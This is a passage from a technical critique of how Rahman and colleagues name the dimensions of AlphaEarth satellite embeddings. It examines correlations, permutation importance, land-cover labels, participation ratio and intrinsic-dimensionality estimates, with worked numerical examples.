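Naming a dimension after its most strongly correlated variable is less reliable because the variables overlap. A48 has a ρ of 0.73 with EVI, 0.72 with leaf area and 0.71 with NDVI, but the choice among them hardly matters because all three describe vegetation. The choice matters much more for A40, which has a correlation of 0.78 with daytime surface temperature and −0.78 with soil organic carbon. Rahman calls A40 a thermal dimension and explains the link with carbon by faster decomposition in warm soils. That explanation is reasonable, but it relies on background knowledge about soils,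 and the correlations alone would support calling A40 a soil carbon dimension equally well.

Neighbouring places resemble each other, so the samples provide far less independent evidence than their number suggests. Treating them as independent makes the sampling error look tiny and a lead of 0.02 look more decisive than it is. A lead this small could also reverse if Florida were left out or Canada were added. A dictionary that listed every variable within, say, 0.05 of the best match would give readers a better idea of what each dimension tracks.

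Rahman also sorted the table of correlations by similarity and found that dimensions linked to temperature form a block, as do those linked to vegetation and to water. He takes this as evidence that training organised the space along physically coherent axes instead of distributing environmental information arbitrarily. The blocks are weak evidence for that. Two highly correlated variables must have similar correlations with any axis, and two axes that both correlate with temperature will have similar profiles even if temperature is spread over all 64 dimensions. A randomly rotated copy of the embedding should therefore show blocks too.

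### Why the three methods disagree

In the results of Rahman's study, rank correlation and the random forests gave the same main variable for 11 of the 64 dimensions, or 17%, and no dimension received the same variable from all three methods. The abstract suggests much more agreement, stating that the strongest relationships "converge across all three analytical methods".

The forests and the correlations agree on 11 dimensions, compared with about two or three if the forests' variable for each dimension were chosen at random from the 26. At least five of the six dimensions in the table above are among the 11, so these two methods support each other where correlations are strongest. The count of labels does not support the claim about all three methods.

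Rahman considers the disagreement expected, because the methods capture different aspects of the embedding. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it weakens the case for the dictionary, because methods that measure different things can't confirm one another's labels.

The four-place example from the beginning shows how much correlation and permutation importance can differ. X has a correlation of 0.89 with temperature and only 0.45 with rainfall, so based on correlation we would label it a temperature dimension. To find its permutation importance, we replace X at each place with a value drawn at random from all the places. The average squared change in X is 0.1, twice its variance of 0.05.

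- Temperature equals 10 + 12.5 × (X + Y). The mean squared error becomes 12.5² × 0.1 = 15.6, temperature has a variance of 25, and R² falls by 0.63.
- Rainfall equals 600 + 1,000 × (X − Y). The mean squared error becomes 1,000² × 0.1 = 100,000, rainfall has a variance of 40,000, and R² falls by 2.5.

The permutation importance of X is therefore four times as high for rainfall as for temperature, which makes X a rainfall dimension by that measure. Both calculations are correct. Temperature drives most of the variation in X and Y, so it dominates the correlations. Rainfall appears only in the small difference between X and Y, so a model needs large weights to recover it, and shuffling either dimension therefore increases the error more for rainfall than for temperature.

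Something similar may have happened with AlphaEarth. Rank correlation assigned 26 of the 64 dimensions to temperature variables, while the forests assigned 14 to urban variables, 12 to hydrology and 12 to terrain. Across all 1,664 pairs, the correlation between the absolute value of ρ and permutation importance was 0.45, so one measure explains only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

Permutation importance can also understate how much a dimension reveals about a variable when other dimensions carry the same information. Suppose k dimensions are exact copies of temperature and a model predicts temperature by averaging them. Shuffling one copy lowers R² by 2/k², which is 2 for a single dimension, 0.5 for each of two copies and 0.125 for each of four. Each copy's importance falls as the number of copies grows, even though any one of them is enough to predict temperature perfectly.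 If the model instead used only one copy, that copy would have an importance of 2 and the others 0, and retraining could easily change which copy the model used.

Shuffling also creates combinations of values that no real place has. Every AlphaEarth embedding has a length of 1, and shuffling generally changes that length. The forest's errors on these inputs are weak evidence of how the embedding represents real land.

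Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Explainability*, tested how informative importance rankings are when inputs are correlated. They trained a neural network to recognise seven crop classes in France from ten colour and infrared bands of the Sentinel-2 satellite, then ranked the bands with three methods. One method, much like permutation importance, sets a band to zero and records the network's loss of confidence. All three rankings looked right because they favoured the parts of the spectrum that experts consider useful for vegetation.

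The researchers next trained new models on only five bands. Models given the five lowest-ranked bands did as well as or better than models given the five highest-ranked. The researchers had also trained the original network twice with the same code, settings and random seed, and the two runs were almost equally accurate, at 0.913 and 0.914. The top-five lists from the two runs differed by only one band, but models given the second run's top five did better than models given the five bands it left out.

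Tahiliani and colleagues also replaced the ten bands with their principal components, which are uncorrelated. Average agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.61 for one pair of ranking methods and from 0.09 to 0.57 for another. It barely changed for a third pair, which already agreed at 0.78. Correlation among the bands seems to have caused much of the disagreement, but it didn't affect all methods equally.

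AlphaEarth's dimensions probably overlap less than satellite bands do, because batch uniformity pushes the embeddings apart, so the problem may be milder. But importance rankings for AlphaEarth's dimensions are similarly unstable. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026) used random forests to predict county crop yields. A05 was by far the most important dimension for corn, and the study could not determine why. The top dimensions for soybeans were very different, even though forests trained on ordinary satellite and climate data had ranked their inputs similarly for the two crops.

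*From Landslide Conditioning Factors to Satellite Embeddings* (2026) ranked all 64 bands for predicting landslides in Nantou, Hong Kong and Emilia. The rankings varied between regions, although band 48 was repeatedly important. If this is Google's A48, then going by the dictionary, vegetation may be the reason, which is plausible for landslides. According to the study, importance identifies influential bands but "does not establish the physical meaning" of any of them.

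### Stability over years and across regions

Rahman tested how stable the dictionary's correlations are by comparing them across years, using 300,000 samples per year. Each dimension has a profile of 26 correlations, and the correlation between its profiles from different years averaged 0.963 across all dimensions. The average for individual dimensions exceeded 0.9 in 59 cases and was lowest for A63 (0.77) and A06 (0.78). A57 was among the most stable, at 0.997, and its ρ with precipitation stayed between about 0.76 and 0.82.

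This stability rules out one unusual year as the source of the labels. Someone who builds a dictionary from 2018 data can expect it to look much the same in 2022. But almost any axis should be stable, because the same trained model computes the embeddings for every year and the country's geography hardly changes. Louisiana is wetter than Nevada each year, so an axis that separates them will correlate with rainfall each year, even if it encodes something else. An axis that mixes rainfall, vegetation and elevation will also have similar correlations with them each year.

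The label holds over time only if A57 also rises at a given place in a wet year and falls in a dry one. Correlations across places do not test this, even when repeated seven times.

In ordinary cross-validation, many test points lie next to training points, so a model can score well by identifying the neighbourhood. For the spatial test, Rahman therefore divided the country into 2° by 2° blocks, about 220 km from north to south, and kept all the points in a block together in either the training or the test data. The transformer's R² fell by only 0.017 on average. The drop was 0.002 for elevation and for both greenness indices, and largest for runoff (0.083), the wettest month's rainfall (0.066) and the clay content of soil (0.046). For random forests, which covered ten variables, R² fell by 0.009 on average.

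These results are good evidence that the embedding as a whole contains environmental information that generalizes to nearby unseen areas. Test blocks can have training blocks around them, so this is an easier test than predicting an entire region the model has never seen, such as the Southwest.

The test also doesn't evaluate single dimensions, although the abstract describes the "dimension-variable relationships" as robust under spatial validation. The figure of 0.017 comes from a model that uses all 64 dimensions together. Such a model can predict rainfall well in every block even if A57 follows rainfall in some blocks and elevation in others, because it can use other dimensions to correct for the difference. Computing the correlation between A57 and precipitation within each block would test the label directly.

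*Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* provides a rough check on Rahman's results in a different country, using survey data from 10,383 fields in six farming regions of Morocco. Its strongest single dimensions matched environmental variables about as well as Rahman's. Besides A49, the greenness dimension mentioned earlier, A38 had a correlation of −0.72 with an index of moisture in vegetation, and A25 had one of 0.71 with a radar measurement that responds to plant structure.

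The dimension named for greenness, however, is A49 in Morocco and A48 in the United States. Embedding dimensions have no natural order, so adjacent numbers don't imply similarity. The difference could arise because Moroccan farmland contains a narrower range of landscapes than a whole continent, in which case the best label depends on the region studied. It could also be a numbering error, if one study counted from 1 and the other from 0.

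### Labels from land-cover experiments

The same numbering problem affects a land-cover study whose results appear in the *"What on Earth is AlphaEarth?" Interactive Dashboard* (2025). Its researchers named dimensions after the types of land they help to recognise rather than after physical variables. They ran more than 130,000 classification experiments around the world, using four algorithms and a global map with 11 classes, such as cropland, mangroves and built-up land.

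For each land-cover class, one study ranked the dimensions by how much they helped decision trees separate the classes, then added them in that order until the classifier reached 98% of the performance it had with all 64. Water needed two dimensions, mangroves four, built-up land five, tree cover six and cropland eight. Shrubland and the moss and lichen class needed the most, at 12 each.

The labels come from these short lists. A dimension on only one class's list is a "specialist", and one on several lists is a "generalist". Of the dimensions, 20 are specialists and 23 are shared by two, three or four classes. The remaining 21 are on no list and have no interpretation.

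The 98% threshold is looser than it sounds. If the full embedding were 95% accurate, an accuracy of 93.1% would meet the threshold, with almost 40% more errors. The threshold also determines which dimensions count as specialists. A dimension that just misses the cut for a second class is a specialist, but it might become a generalist if the threshold were 99%. Benson and colleagues could distinguish many groups of land classes with a typical dimension, so a dimension that appears on only one short list doesn't necessarily respond to only one kind of land.

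To label the shared dimensions, the researchers looked for a property that the classes have in common or, if they found none, for places where the classes occur together. This leaves a lot of room for invention, because such a link can probably be found between almost any two kinds of land. For example, they labeled one dimension shared by mangroves and by moss and lichen "extreme conditions" because both grow under stress.

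The numbering has to be matched before these labels can be compared with the dictionary. Rahman uses Google's names, which start at A00. The land-cover study numbers its dimensions from A01 to A64, but Google's dataset has no dimension named A64, which the study identifies as a specialist for water. The simplest explanation is that the study counts from 1, so its A58 would be Google's A57. The dashboard's description uses the term "embedding positions", which fits this reading but does not prove it. The table gives the labels under both numberings.

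| Google's name | Dictionary label | Land-cover label, shifted by one | Land-cover label, same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A57 | Precipitation | None | Moss and lichen |
| A48 | Greenness (EVI) | None | None |
| A00 | Evapotranspiration | None | No such number |
| A40 | Daytime surface temperature | Grassland | Grassland, shrubland |
| A26 | Tree cover | Mangroves | Shrubland |
| A50 | Mean air temperature | Cropland, shrubland, tree cover | Cropland |
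| A14 | Night-time surface temperature | Moss and lichen, snow and ice | Cropland, grassland, wetland |

Some pairs make sense when the dimension numbers are shifted. Snow, ice and lichen fit a dimension that follows night-time temperature because they are found in cold places. The mangrove pair makes some sense because mangroves are trees, although the two dimensions that the study links specifically to general tree cover are different ones. Both pairs fit less well without the shift, but plausible pairs are so easy to find that this doesn't show which numbering is correct.

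If the shift is right, the dimensions that the dictionary links most clearly to rain, greenness and evapotranspiration are all among the 21 without an interpretation. That would put three of the six strong dimensions among the 21, close to the two expected by chance. The 21 would also include A05, the best dimension for predicting corn yields, and A16, even though A16 received unusually high attention from most other dimensions inside Rahman's transformer.

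This does not mean that one set of labels is wrong. A57 may follow rainfall closely, but rainfall may help little in telling a field from a meadow in the same valley. Or A57 may be useful but redundant because two or three higher-ranked dimensions already supply the same information. The lists show which dimensions were useful for particular tasks and which were not needed, but they do not show what any dimension encodes.

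### Why a few dimensions are not one

Two to 12 dimensions are enough to reach 98% of full performance, which might suggest that information about each class is concentrated in a few dimensions. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for photographs. They trained linear probes to predict a photo's latitude and longitude from the internal values of several image models, ranked the dimensions by the size of their probe weights, and trained new probes on only the top-ranked ones. About 40% of the dimensions were enough for nearly the best R² in every model. In two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text, the top 10% gave 90% of the best performance.

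Locatelli and colleagues conclude that a compact subset of dimensions holds the geographic information. But the two Qwen models have 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions, so the top 10% is about 205 and 358 of them, and no single one could be called the latitude dimension. To make the model place an Egyptian pyramid in Italy, the researchers replaced half of the selected geographic dimensions in the pyramid photo with values from a photo of the Trevi Fountain. The model then described the Step Pyramid as being in Rome, though longer descriptions often became repetitive or mixed the two places.

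A small subset of dimensions can also predict a concept well without any of them being special. Suppose again that the embeddings vary equally in only ten directions, with the axes at random angles to them. Then almost any ten of the 64 dimensions determine the other 54, so a linear probe on those ten can recover everything that a probe on all 64 could. For a concept that the embedding encodes perfectly, one randomly chosen dimension would give an R² of 0.1 on average, three would give 0.3 and ten would give 1. R² would rise faster if the dimensions were chosen well. A dozen dimensions could therefore be enough to predict a concept that is spread over all 64.

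Comparing the chosen dimensions with random sets of the same size would distinguish between the two explanations. If two chosen dimensions identify water far better than two random ones, they are specifically related to water. If 12 chosen dimensions identify shrubland hardly better than 12 random ones, the result reflects redundancy in the embedding and is no reason to name the 12 after shrubs. How much redundancy to expect depends on how many directions AlphaEarth's embeddings actually vary in.

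## What does the participation ratio show?

Rahman and colleagues report a participation ratio of 13.3 for the AlphaEarth embeddings of the contiguous United States. They take this to mean that the 64 dimensions "effectively span approximately 13 independent directions of variation". The participation ratio measures how evenly the variance is divided among the principal components. It helps us judge how surprising a correlation between one dimension and rainfall is, but not whether any dimension deserves a label.

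### How the ratio counts directions

Principal component analysis starts from the covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each dimension on its diagonal and the covariances between dimensions everywhere else. Each principal component has an eigenvalue λ, which is the variance of the data along that component. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of the eigenvalues gives that component's share of the variance, p. The formula then becomes PR = 1/Σp². When one component holds all the variance, PR is 1. When d components each hold 1/d of the variance, Σp² is d × (1/d)² = 1/d, so PR is d.

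These are also the lowest and highest possible values. No share exceeds 1, so p² is never larger than p, and Σp² can't exceed Σp, which is 1. Σ(p − 1/d)² equals Σp² − 1/d, and a sum of squares can't be negative, so Σp² is at least 1/d.

In the four-place example, the components held 80% and 20% of the variance, so the participation ratio is 1/(0.64 + 0.04) = 1.47.

### From physics to neuroscience

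*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how similar language models' answers are, credits the participation ratio to a 1970 paper by Bell and Dean and to later work in neuroscience. Physicists use it to measure localisation. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) gives the example of Anderson localisation, in which disorder in a material confines a wave to a small part of the material. In that case, the shares are the fractions of the wave at each site, and the ratio is the effective number of sites the wave occupies. Neuroscientists apply the same formula to shares of variance, partly because they then don't have to choose an arbitrary cutoff such as 95% of the variance.

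Rahman and colleagues took the measure from *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017). Gao and colleagues studied the motor cortex of two monkeys reaching in eight directions and found a participation ratio of 7.1 for 109 neurons in one monkey and 4.6 for 42 neurons in the other.

To explain these low values, Gao and colleagues proved that the ratio cannot exceed a quantity they call neural task complexity, which grows with the range of the task (here, the duration and direction of a reach) and shrinks if neural activity changes slowly over that range. The limits were 10.5 and 8.6 for the two monkeys. Leaving out a third or more of the neurons hardly changed the ratio, as the theory predicted. A simple task and smooth activity were enough to keep the ratio low, so the monkeys' brains were not necessarily simple.

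AlphaEarth's value likewise depends on which places the sample contains. The contiguous United States has no ice sheets and hardly any tropical rainforest, so a worldwide sample could give a different ratio. Calculating the ratio separately for each of the seven years gave 12.9 ± 0.12, but the samples all cover the same country.

### The correlations behind 13.3

One can also compute the ratio without finding the eigenvalues, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) points out. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the variances on the diagonal of the covariance matrix, and the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the matrix's squared entries.

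Suppose we standardise the d dimensions so that each has a variance of 1. The diagonal then adds up to d. The other d(d − 1) entries are correlations r, so the squares of all the entries add up to d + d(d − 1) × mean r². Dividing d² by this gives

PR = d / (1 + (d − 1) × mean r²).

In *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2015) derived this formula for neurons that are all equally correlated with one another. It implies that if every correlation is 0.25, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.25² = 16, even with thousands of dimensions.

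For AlphaEarth, d is 64 and PR is 13.3. If the dimensions have equal variances, their mean squared correlation is (64/13.3 − 1)/63 = 0.061. The typical size of a correlation between two dimensions is the square root of this, about 0.25.

Rahman and colleagues also counted 47 pairs of dimensions, out of 2,016, with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. If the correlations followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.246, about 85 pairs would exceed that threshold. A standard deviation of 0.22 would give 47.

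Unequal variances could explain the gap, because they lower the participation ratio even when the dimensions are uncorrelated. If the standard deviation of the variances equalled their mean, a ratio of 13.3 would imply a typical correlation of only 0.21. The count may also use rank correlations, while the ratio uses ordinary covariances. The two results are roughly consistent, and both indicate many weak correlations and a few strong ones.

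Rahman and colleagues conclude from the 47 pairs that the space is "moderately disentangled", since most dimensions are not redundant. The count supports the claim about redundancy but not the one about disentanglement, because two uncorrelated dimensions can each mix temperature and moisture, as the example of T and M showed.

### How a few large components set the value

The first principal component holds 17.6% of the variance and the second 11.5%. The squares of these shares are 0.031 and 0.013. The sum of squares over all components, Σp², is the inverse of the participation ratio, 1/13.3 = 0.075. The first two components therefore hold 29% of the variance but supply about 59% of this sum. If we removed them and recalculated the shares, the ratio would rise from 13.3 to about 16, even though there would be two fewer directions.

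A participation ratio near 13 doesn't necessarily mean that the data vary in 13 directions and hardly at all in the rest. The table compares two invented datasets with almost the same ratio.

| Shares of variance | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 components with equal shares | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| One component with 26%, 63 others with equal shares | 13.1 | 38 | 56 |

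The effective rank is exp(−Σp ln p), the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Like the participation ratio, it runs from 1 to d, but small components affect it more. The participation ratio squares each share, so a component with a 1% share adds only 0.0001 to Σp², and even dozens of them add little. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* notes that the two measures often agree on which dataset has more dimensions, but can differ considerably when many small components hold much of the variance.

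The last column of the table depends heavily on the chosen threshold. *Foundation-Model Earth Representations Enable Regional-Scale Forest Aboveground Biomass Monitoring* (Lamahewage and Witharana, 2026) used AlphaEarth embeddings to estimate the mass of trees in forest plots in the northeastern United States. In that study, 32 components explained 90% of the variance, 54 explained 95% and 92 explained 99%.

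These counts can't be compared directly with 13.3. Lamahewage and Witharana described each plot by the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of every dimension, giving 256 variables. They conclude from the reduction to 54 components that the embeddings are highly structured. But a plot covers only a few pixels, so the mean, minimum and maximum of one dimension must be very similar. Much of the reduction would occur even if the 64 dimensions were unrelated.

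*From Landslide Conditioning Factors to Satellite Embeddings* gives a cleaner count, taken directly from the 64 standardised dimensions. Thirteen components held 90% of the variance in Nantou and in Hong Kong, and about 15 did in the Italian study area. The similarity between 13 and 13.3 is a coincidence, since the areas are much smaller and the measure is different.

The landslide study also found that its models predicted landslides slightly better from all 64 dimensions than from the 13 to 15 largest components, in all three areas. The smaller components, which hold the last 10% of the variance, therefore probably contain something useful about landslides. A component's variance measures how much the embedding changes along it, which can differ greatly from how much that change matters to a user.

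### Why the ratio cannot detect disentanglement

If a rotation R turns every embedding u into Ru, the covariance matrix C becomes RCRᵀ. The principal components turn with the data, but the variance along each one stays the same, so the participation ratio doesn't change. For example, it is the same whether the axes are the pure T and M or their mixtures.

| Axes | Variances | Covariance | Participation ratio |
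|---|---|---|---|
| T and M | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 2² / (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.6 |
| (T + M)/√2 and (T − M)/√2 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 2² / (2.25 + 0.25) = 1.6 |

Rahman and colleagues cite the participation ratio of 13.3 as evidence that "variance is spread across many axes rather than concentrated in isolated ones" when they explain why A59 alone does not encode temperature. This is true of the principal components, but the argument about A59 requires it to be true of the dimensions A00 to A63, which doesn't follow from the ratio.

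The participation ratio can't show whether concepts are spread across dimensions. An embedding could have 13 dimensions that each follow one independent concept, with equal variance, and 51 that never change. It would be perfectly disentangled and have a participation ratio of 13. A random rotation would spread each concept over all 64 dimensions and leave the ratio at 13. Rahman and colleagues may well be right that AlphaEarth's encoding is distributed, but the gap between what single dimensions and the whole embedding can predict is better evidence for it.

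A more suitable measure follows the ratio's original use in physics. It replaces the shares of variance with the weights w of a single direction, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The number of dimensions that the direction effectively uses is then 1/Σw⁴, which is 1 for a single axis, 2 for an equal mixture of two axes and about 22 for a typical random direction in 64 dimensions. Unlike the ratio for variance, this measure changes when the axes rotate. For a temperature probe, a value near 1 would support a temperature label, and a value near 22 would suggest that the axes are arbitrary. The result would need checking on several samples, because correlated dimensions can substitute for one another in a probe.

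### What counts as a surprising correlation?

The variance-based ratio helps in judging A57's correlation of 0.78 with precipitation. The fewer directions the embeddings vary in, the weaker this correlation is as evidence that A57 is a special axis.

If a variable follows a randomly chosen direction in the embedding, its correlation with a randomly oriented axis is typically about 1/√PR. A participation ratio (PR) of 13.3 gives a correlation of 0.27, about twice the value for 64 equally varying directions.

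Temperature and rainfall probably follow larger principal components than a random direction would. If the dimensions are standardised, the squares of their correlations with a principal component add up to its eigenvalue, so the mean square is the component's share of the variance. Using the published shares as an approximation, a typical correlation is √0.176 = 0.42 with the first component and √0.115 = 0.34 with the second, however the axes are oriented. With random axes, the strongest of the 64 correlations would typically be about 0.8 for the first component and 0.7 for the second.

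Rahman and colleagues interpret the first component as moisture and vegetation because of its high loadings on A48, A57, A56 and A18. They interpret the second, with high loadings on A40, A42 and A50, as temperature. If rainfall followed the first component closely, a correlation of 0.78 for the best dimension would be about what we would expect by chance. Rainfall surely doesn't follow it exactly, so the chance value is somewhat lower. A40's correlation of 0.78 with daytime surface temperature is a little above the chance value for the second component, but it is also the best result among several temperature variables. Even the dictionary's strongest correlations are therefore weak evidence that training produced a separate axis for rainfall or temperature.

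### Scaling and sample size

Multiplying every dimension by the same number leaves the participation ratio unchanged, but rescaling only some of them changes it. Measuring T in tenths of a unit would raise its variance to 100 and its covariance with M to 5. The ratio for T and M would fall from 1.6 to 1.01, although the data would contain the same information.

AlphaEarth's dimensions already share a scale, because together they form a vector of length 1. Rahman and colleagues kept this scale, so dimensions that vary more have more influence on the result. The forest and landslide studies standardised their variables first, which gives a nearly constant dimension as much influence as any other. Both choices are acceptable, but they can produce different numbers.

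An analysis that doesn't subtract the average embedding may produce one dominant direction that mostly reflects what all the places have in common.

Small samples make the estimated ratio too low. Suppose 64 dimensions have equal variances and no correlation, so the true ratio is 64. In a sample of 100 points, the correlations between dimensions have a mean square of about 1/100 by chance, which lowers the estimated ratio to about 64/(1 + 63/100) ≈ 39.

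Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a more general approximation. The reciprocal of the measured ratio is about 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR, where P is the number of samples, Q is the number of neurons, and PR is the true participation ratio. The 1/Q term applies when the neurons are a sample from a larger population. An AlphaEarth dataset contains all 64 dimensions, so that term drops out. For 100 points the formula again gives 39.

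Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out the products that pair a sample or neuron with itself. In simulations with a true dimensionality of 50, their estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, while the usual estimate was much too low.

Rahman and colleagues computed the figure of 13.3 from a million embeddings. Even if the similarity of neighbouring places made these equivalent to only 10,000 independent points, the correction would be about 0.02. The bias is much more serious for local participation ratios, which they computed from 100 neighbours each.

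### Counting dimensions from distances

Intrinsic dimensionality is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a small neighbourhood of the data. A rolled-up sheet of paper occupies three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimensionality is two, because two coordinates can locate any point on the sheet.

Rahman and colleagues estimated it with Levina and Bickel's method, which uses the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours. In m dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵐ. Doubling the distance gives four times as many neighbours on a sheet, but about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. So in ten dimensions most neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one, and half lie in the outermost 7% of the radius.

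The estimator measures this crowding. If r_j is the distance to the j-th neighbour, ln(r_k/r_j) has an average of 1/m over the nearer neighbours. The estimate of m is therefore

1 / [the mean of ln(r_k/r_j) for j = 1 to k − 1].

At 200,000 locations, the mean estimate was 10.4 with 20 neighbours and 9.3 with 100. Values were highest along mountain fronts and in transitions between biomes, and lowest in the Great Plains, where the landscape is more uniform.

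The estimates with 20 neighbours had a standard deviation of 3.6 across locations, and sampling alone accounts for about half of that variance. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues, 2025) gives the estimator's variance as roughly m²/(k − 3), where m is the dimensionality and k is the number of neighbours. For a dimensionality of 10.4 and 20 neighbours, the standard deviation from sampling is about 2.5. The broad regional pattern may still be real, but a difference between two individual points is weak evidence that the land differs.

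### Does the gap between 10.4 and 13.3 show curvature?

Rahman and colleagues divide 10.4 by 13.3 to get 0.78. They argue that a flat manifold (a flat sheet of any number of dimensions) would give a ratio near 1, so a lower value indicates that the data are "genuinely curved".

Curvature can have this effect. A circle has an intrinsic dimensionality of 1, but its points vary equally in two directions, so its participation ratio is 2 and the quotient is 0.5. The monkeys' reaches varied in only two ways, time and direction, yet the neural activity had participation ratios of 7.1 and 4.6. Gao and colleagues attribute these higher values to how the two-dimensional surface of activity curves through the space.

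However, a flat sheet gives a quotient near 1 only if the data vary about equally in all its directions. The participation ratio can't exceed the number of directions in which the data vary, so the true quotient for any flat sheet is at least 1. For example, if T and M follow bell curves, their values fill a flat, two-dimensional sheet with a participation ratio of 1.6, so the quotient is 1.25. AlphaEarth's components have very unequal variances, so a flat dataset with the same components should have a quotient well above 1.

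This makes 0.78 harder to reconcile with a flat sheet, but separate clusters can have the same effect as curvature. For example, a dataset could consist of three short, straight lines centred on the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each point's neighbours lie along one line, so the intrinsic dimensionality is 1, but the distances between the lines make the overall participation ratio close to 2 without any curvature. Forests, deserts and cropland could form similar clusters in an embedding, especially since AlphaEarth's training pushes different places apart.

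The estimate of 10.4 could also be too low. The method assumes that points are spread evenly around each location, but in ten or more dimensions most points lie near an edge of the data, with few neighbours on one side. This usually lowers the estimate, by more when the sample is sparse.

A fairer comparison would apply the same estimator to simulated flat data with the same 64 eigenvalues and the same number of points. If the estimate for the simulated data were also about 10, the quotient would not be evidence of curvature.

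AlphaEarth's embeddings have one source of curvature by design, since they all lie on a sphere, but this alone can't explain the result. Points spread evenly over that sphere would have an intrinsic dimensionality of 63 and a participation ratio of 64, so the quotient would be 0.98.

### Other estimates for Earth embeddings

Rahman and colleagues compare their value of about 10 with a range of 2 to 10 that Rao and colleagues found for location encoders, models that turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding. But Rao and colleagues also measured AlphaEarth itself, using 2024 embeddings at about 100,000 places around the world. The Levina–Bickel method gave 7.8 with 20 neighbours, two other distance-based methods gave 8.6 and 9.5, and an angle-based method gave 4.7.

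The difference between 7.8 and 10.4 doesn't necessarily mean that the United States is more complex than the world. Rao and colleagues had half as many points for a much larger area, so each point's neighbours were probably less similar to it. They also combined the local estimates with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values. The harmonic mean of estimates that average 10.4 and have a standard deviation of 3.6 would be roughly 9.2.

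Averaging AlphaEarth's embeddings within a 500-metre radius lowered the Levina–Bickel estimate from 7.8 to 6.5. Some of the local variation therefore comes from fine detail, such as differences between neighbouring fields.

Rao and colleagues see intrinsic dimensionality as a way to compare models without labelled data. Location encoders that scored higher on the angle-based measure generally predicted variables such as air temperature and elevation better. When they enlarged the embedding of one encoder, SatCLIP, the number of principal components needed to describe it rose sharply, but its intrinsic dimensionality changed much less and the encoder's predictions did not improve.

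The location encoders also reveal a problem with using intrinsic dimensionality to detect curvature. Their only inputs are two coordinates, so the outputs of a smooth encoder lie on a surface with at most two dimensions. The estimates for SatCLIP were close to 2 with the Levina–Bickel method, but those for another encoder, GeoCLIP, were about 11. GeoCLIP's surface presumably folds so tightly that, at the spacing of the sampled points, it seems to fill many dimensions. Curvature can therefore raise the estimated intrinsic dimensionality as well as the participation ratio, and their quotient can't separate the two effects. Finding out whether AlphaEarth's directions of variation turn from place to place requires comparing the directions themselves.

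## How are dimensions named from local principal components?

Rahman and colleagues ran a separate principal component analysis around each of 10,000 locations, using only that location's neighbours instead of the whole dataset. This local PCA showed how far the main directions of variation turn from place to place and which dimensions matter most in each region. In the regional results, A59 appears as a temperature dimension of the Great Plains.

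### From 100 neighbours to a name

The naming procedure has five steps.

1. Choose 10,000 probe locations across the contiguous United States and take the embeddings of 100 neighbours of each.
2. Compute the 64 × 64 covariance matrix of those 100 embeddings and find its principal components.
3. Rank the dimensions by their loadings on the components that explain the most local variance, and note the top three.
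4. Look up each top dimension in the dimension dictionary to find its environmental variable and theme, such as temperature or vegetation.
5. For each of six regions, work out how often each dimension is in the top three. The most frequent ones go into the region's profile.

The first three steps use only embeddings. Step 4 adds environmental meaning using the nationwide correlations from *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*.

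The neighbours are probably the nearest points on the map, not the places with the most similar embeddings. Rahman and colleagues write that 100 neighbours span about 25 to 50 km, which fits, since 100 adjacent points on their grid cover a circle about 27 km wide. They also interpret larger neighbourhoods as larger geographical areas.

The choice of neighbours matters because the 100 most similar embeddings could come from anywhere in the country. They would also form a roughly round cloud, since picking the nearest points cuts the data off at the same distance in every direction. A round cloud has no clear longest direction, so its first component is close to arbitrary. The embeddings of neighbours on the map can instead form a long, thin cloud if the land around a location varies mainly in one way.

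The intrinsic dimensionality estimates, in contrast, depend on distances between embeddings. If the local PCA used neighbours on the map, the two analyses describe different sets of places, even though their averages are almost the same (10.4 for intrinsic dimensionality and 10.0 for the local participation ratio).

A dimension can reach the top three simply because it varies a lot locally. If a dimension has loading w on a component with variance λ, the sum of λw² over all 64 components equals the dimension's own variance. Scoring dimensions by this sum would therefore rank them by local variance, and the PCA would add nothing. Using only the largest components changes the ranking somewhat, in favour of dimensions that vary together with others.

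### A worked example

Consider four neighbouring fields and an embedding with three dimensions. The table gives each dimension's difference from its average over the four fields.

| Field | X | Y | Z | Irrigated | Soil | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | Clay | 15 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | Yes | Sand | 15 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | No | Clay | 15 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | No | Sand | 15 |

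Suppose a nationwide dictionary lists X as temperature, Y as rainfall and Z as vegetation. The variances of X, Y and Z are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. The covariance of X and Y is 0.02, and the other covariances are zero.

The first principal component has loadings of 0.89 on X, 0.45 on Y and 0 on Z. It accounts for 0.05 of the total variance of 0.06, or 83%. The second component is Z alone and accounts for the other 17%. X has the largest loading on the largest component, so under this procedure a temperature dimension counts as dominant in these fields.

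All four fields have the same temperature. X separates the irrigated fields from the others, but it could still correlate with temperature nationwide if irrigation is more common in hot regions. The dictionary entry would then be correct for the country but would misdescribe how these four fields differ.

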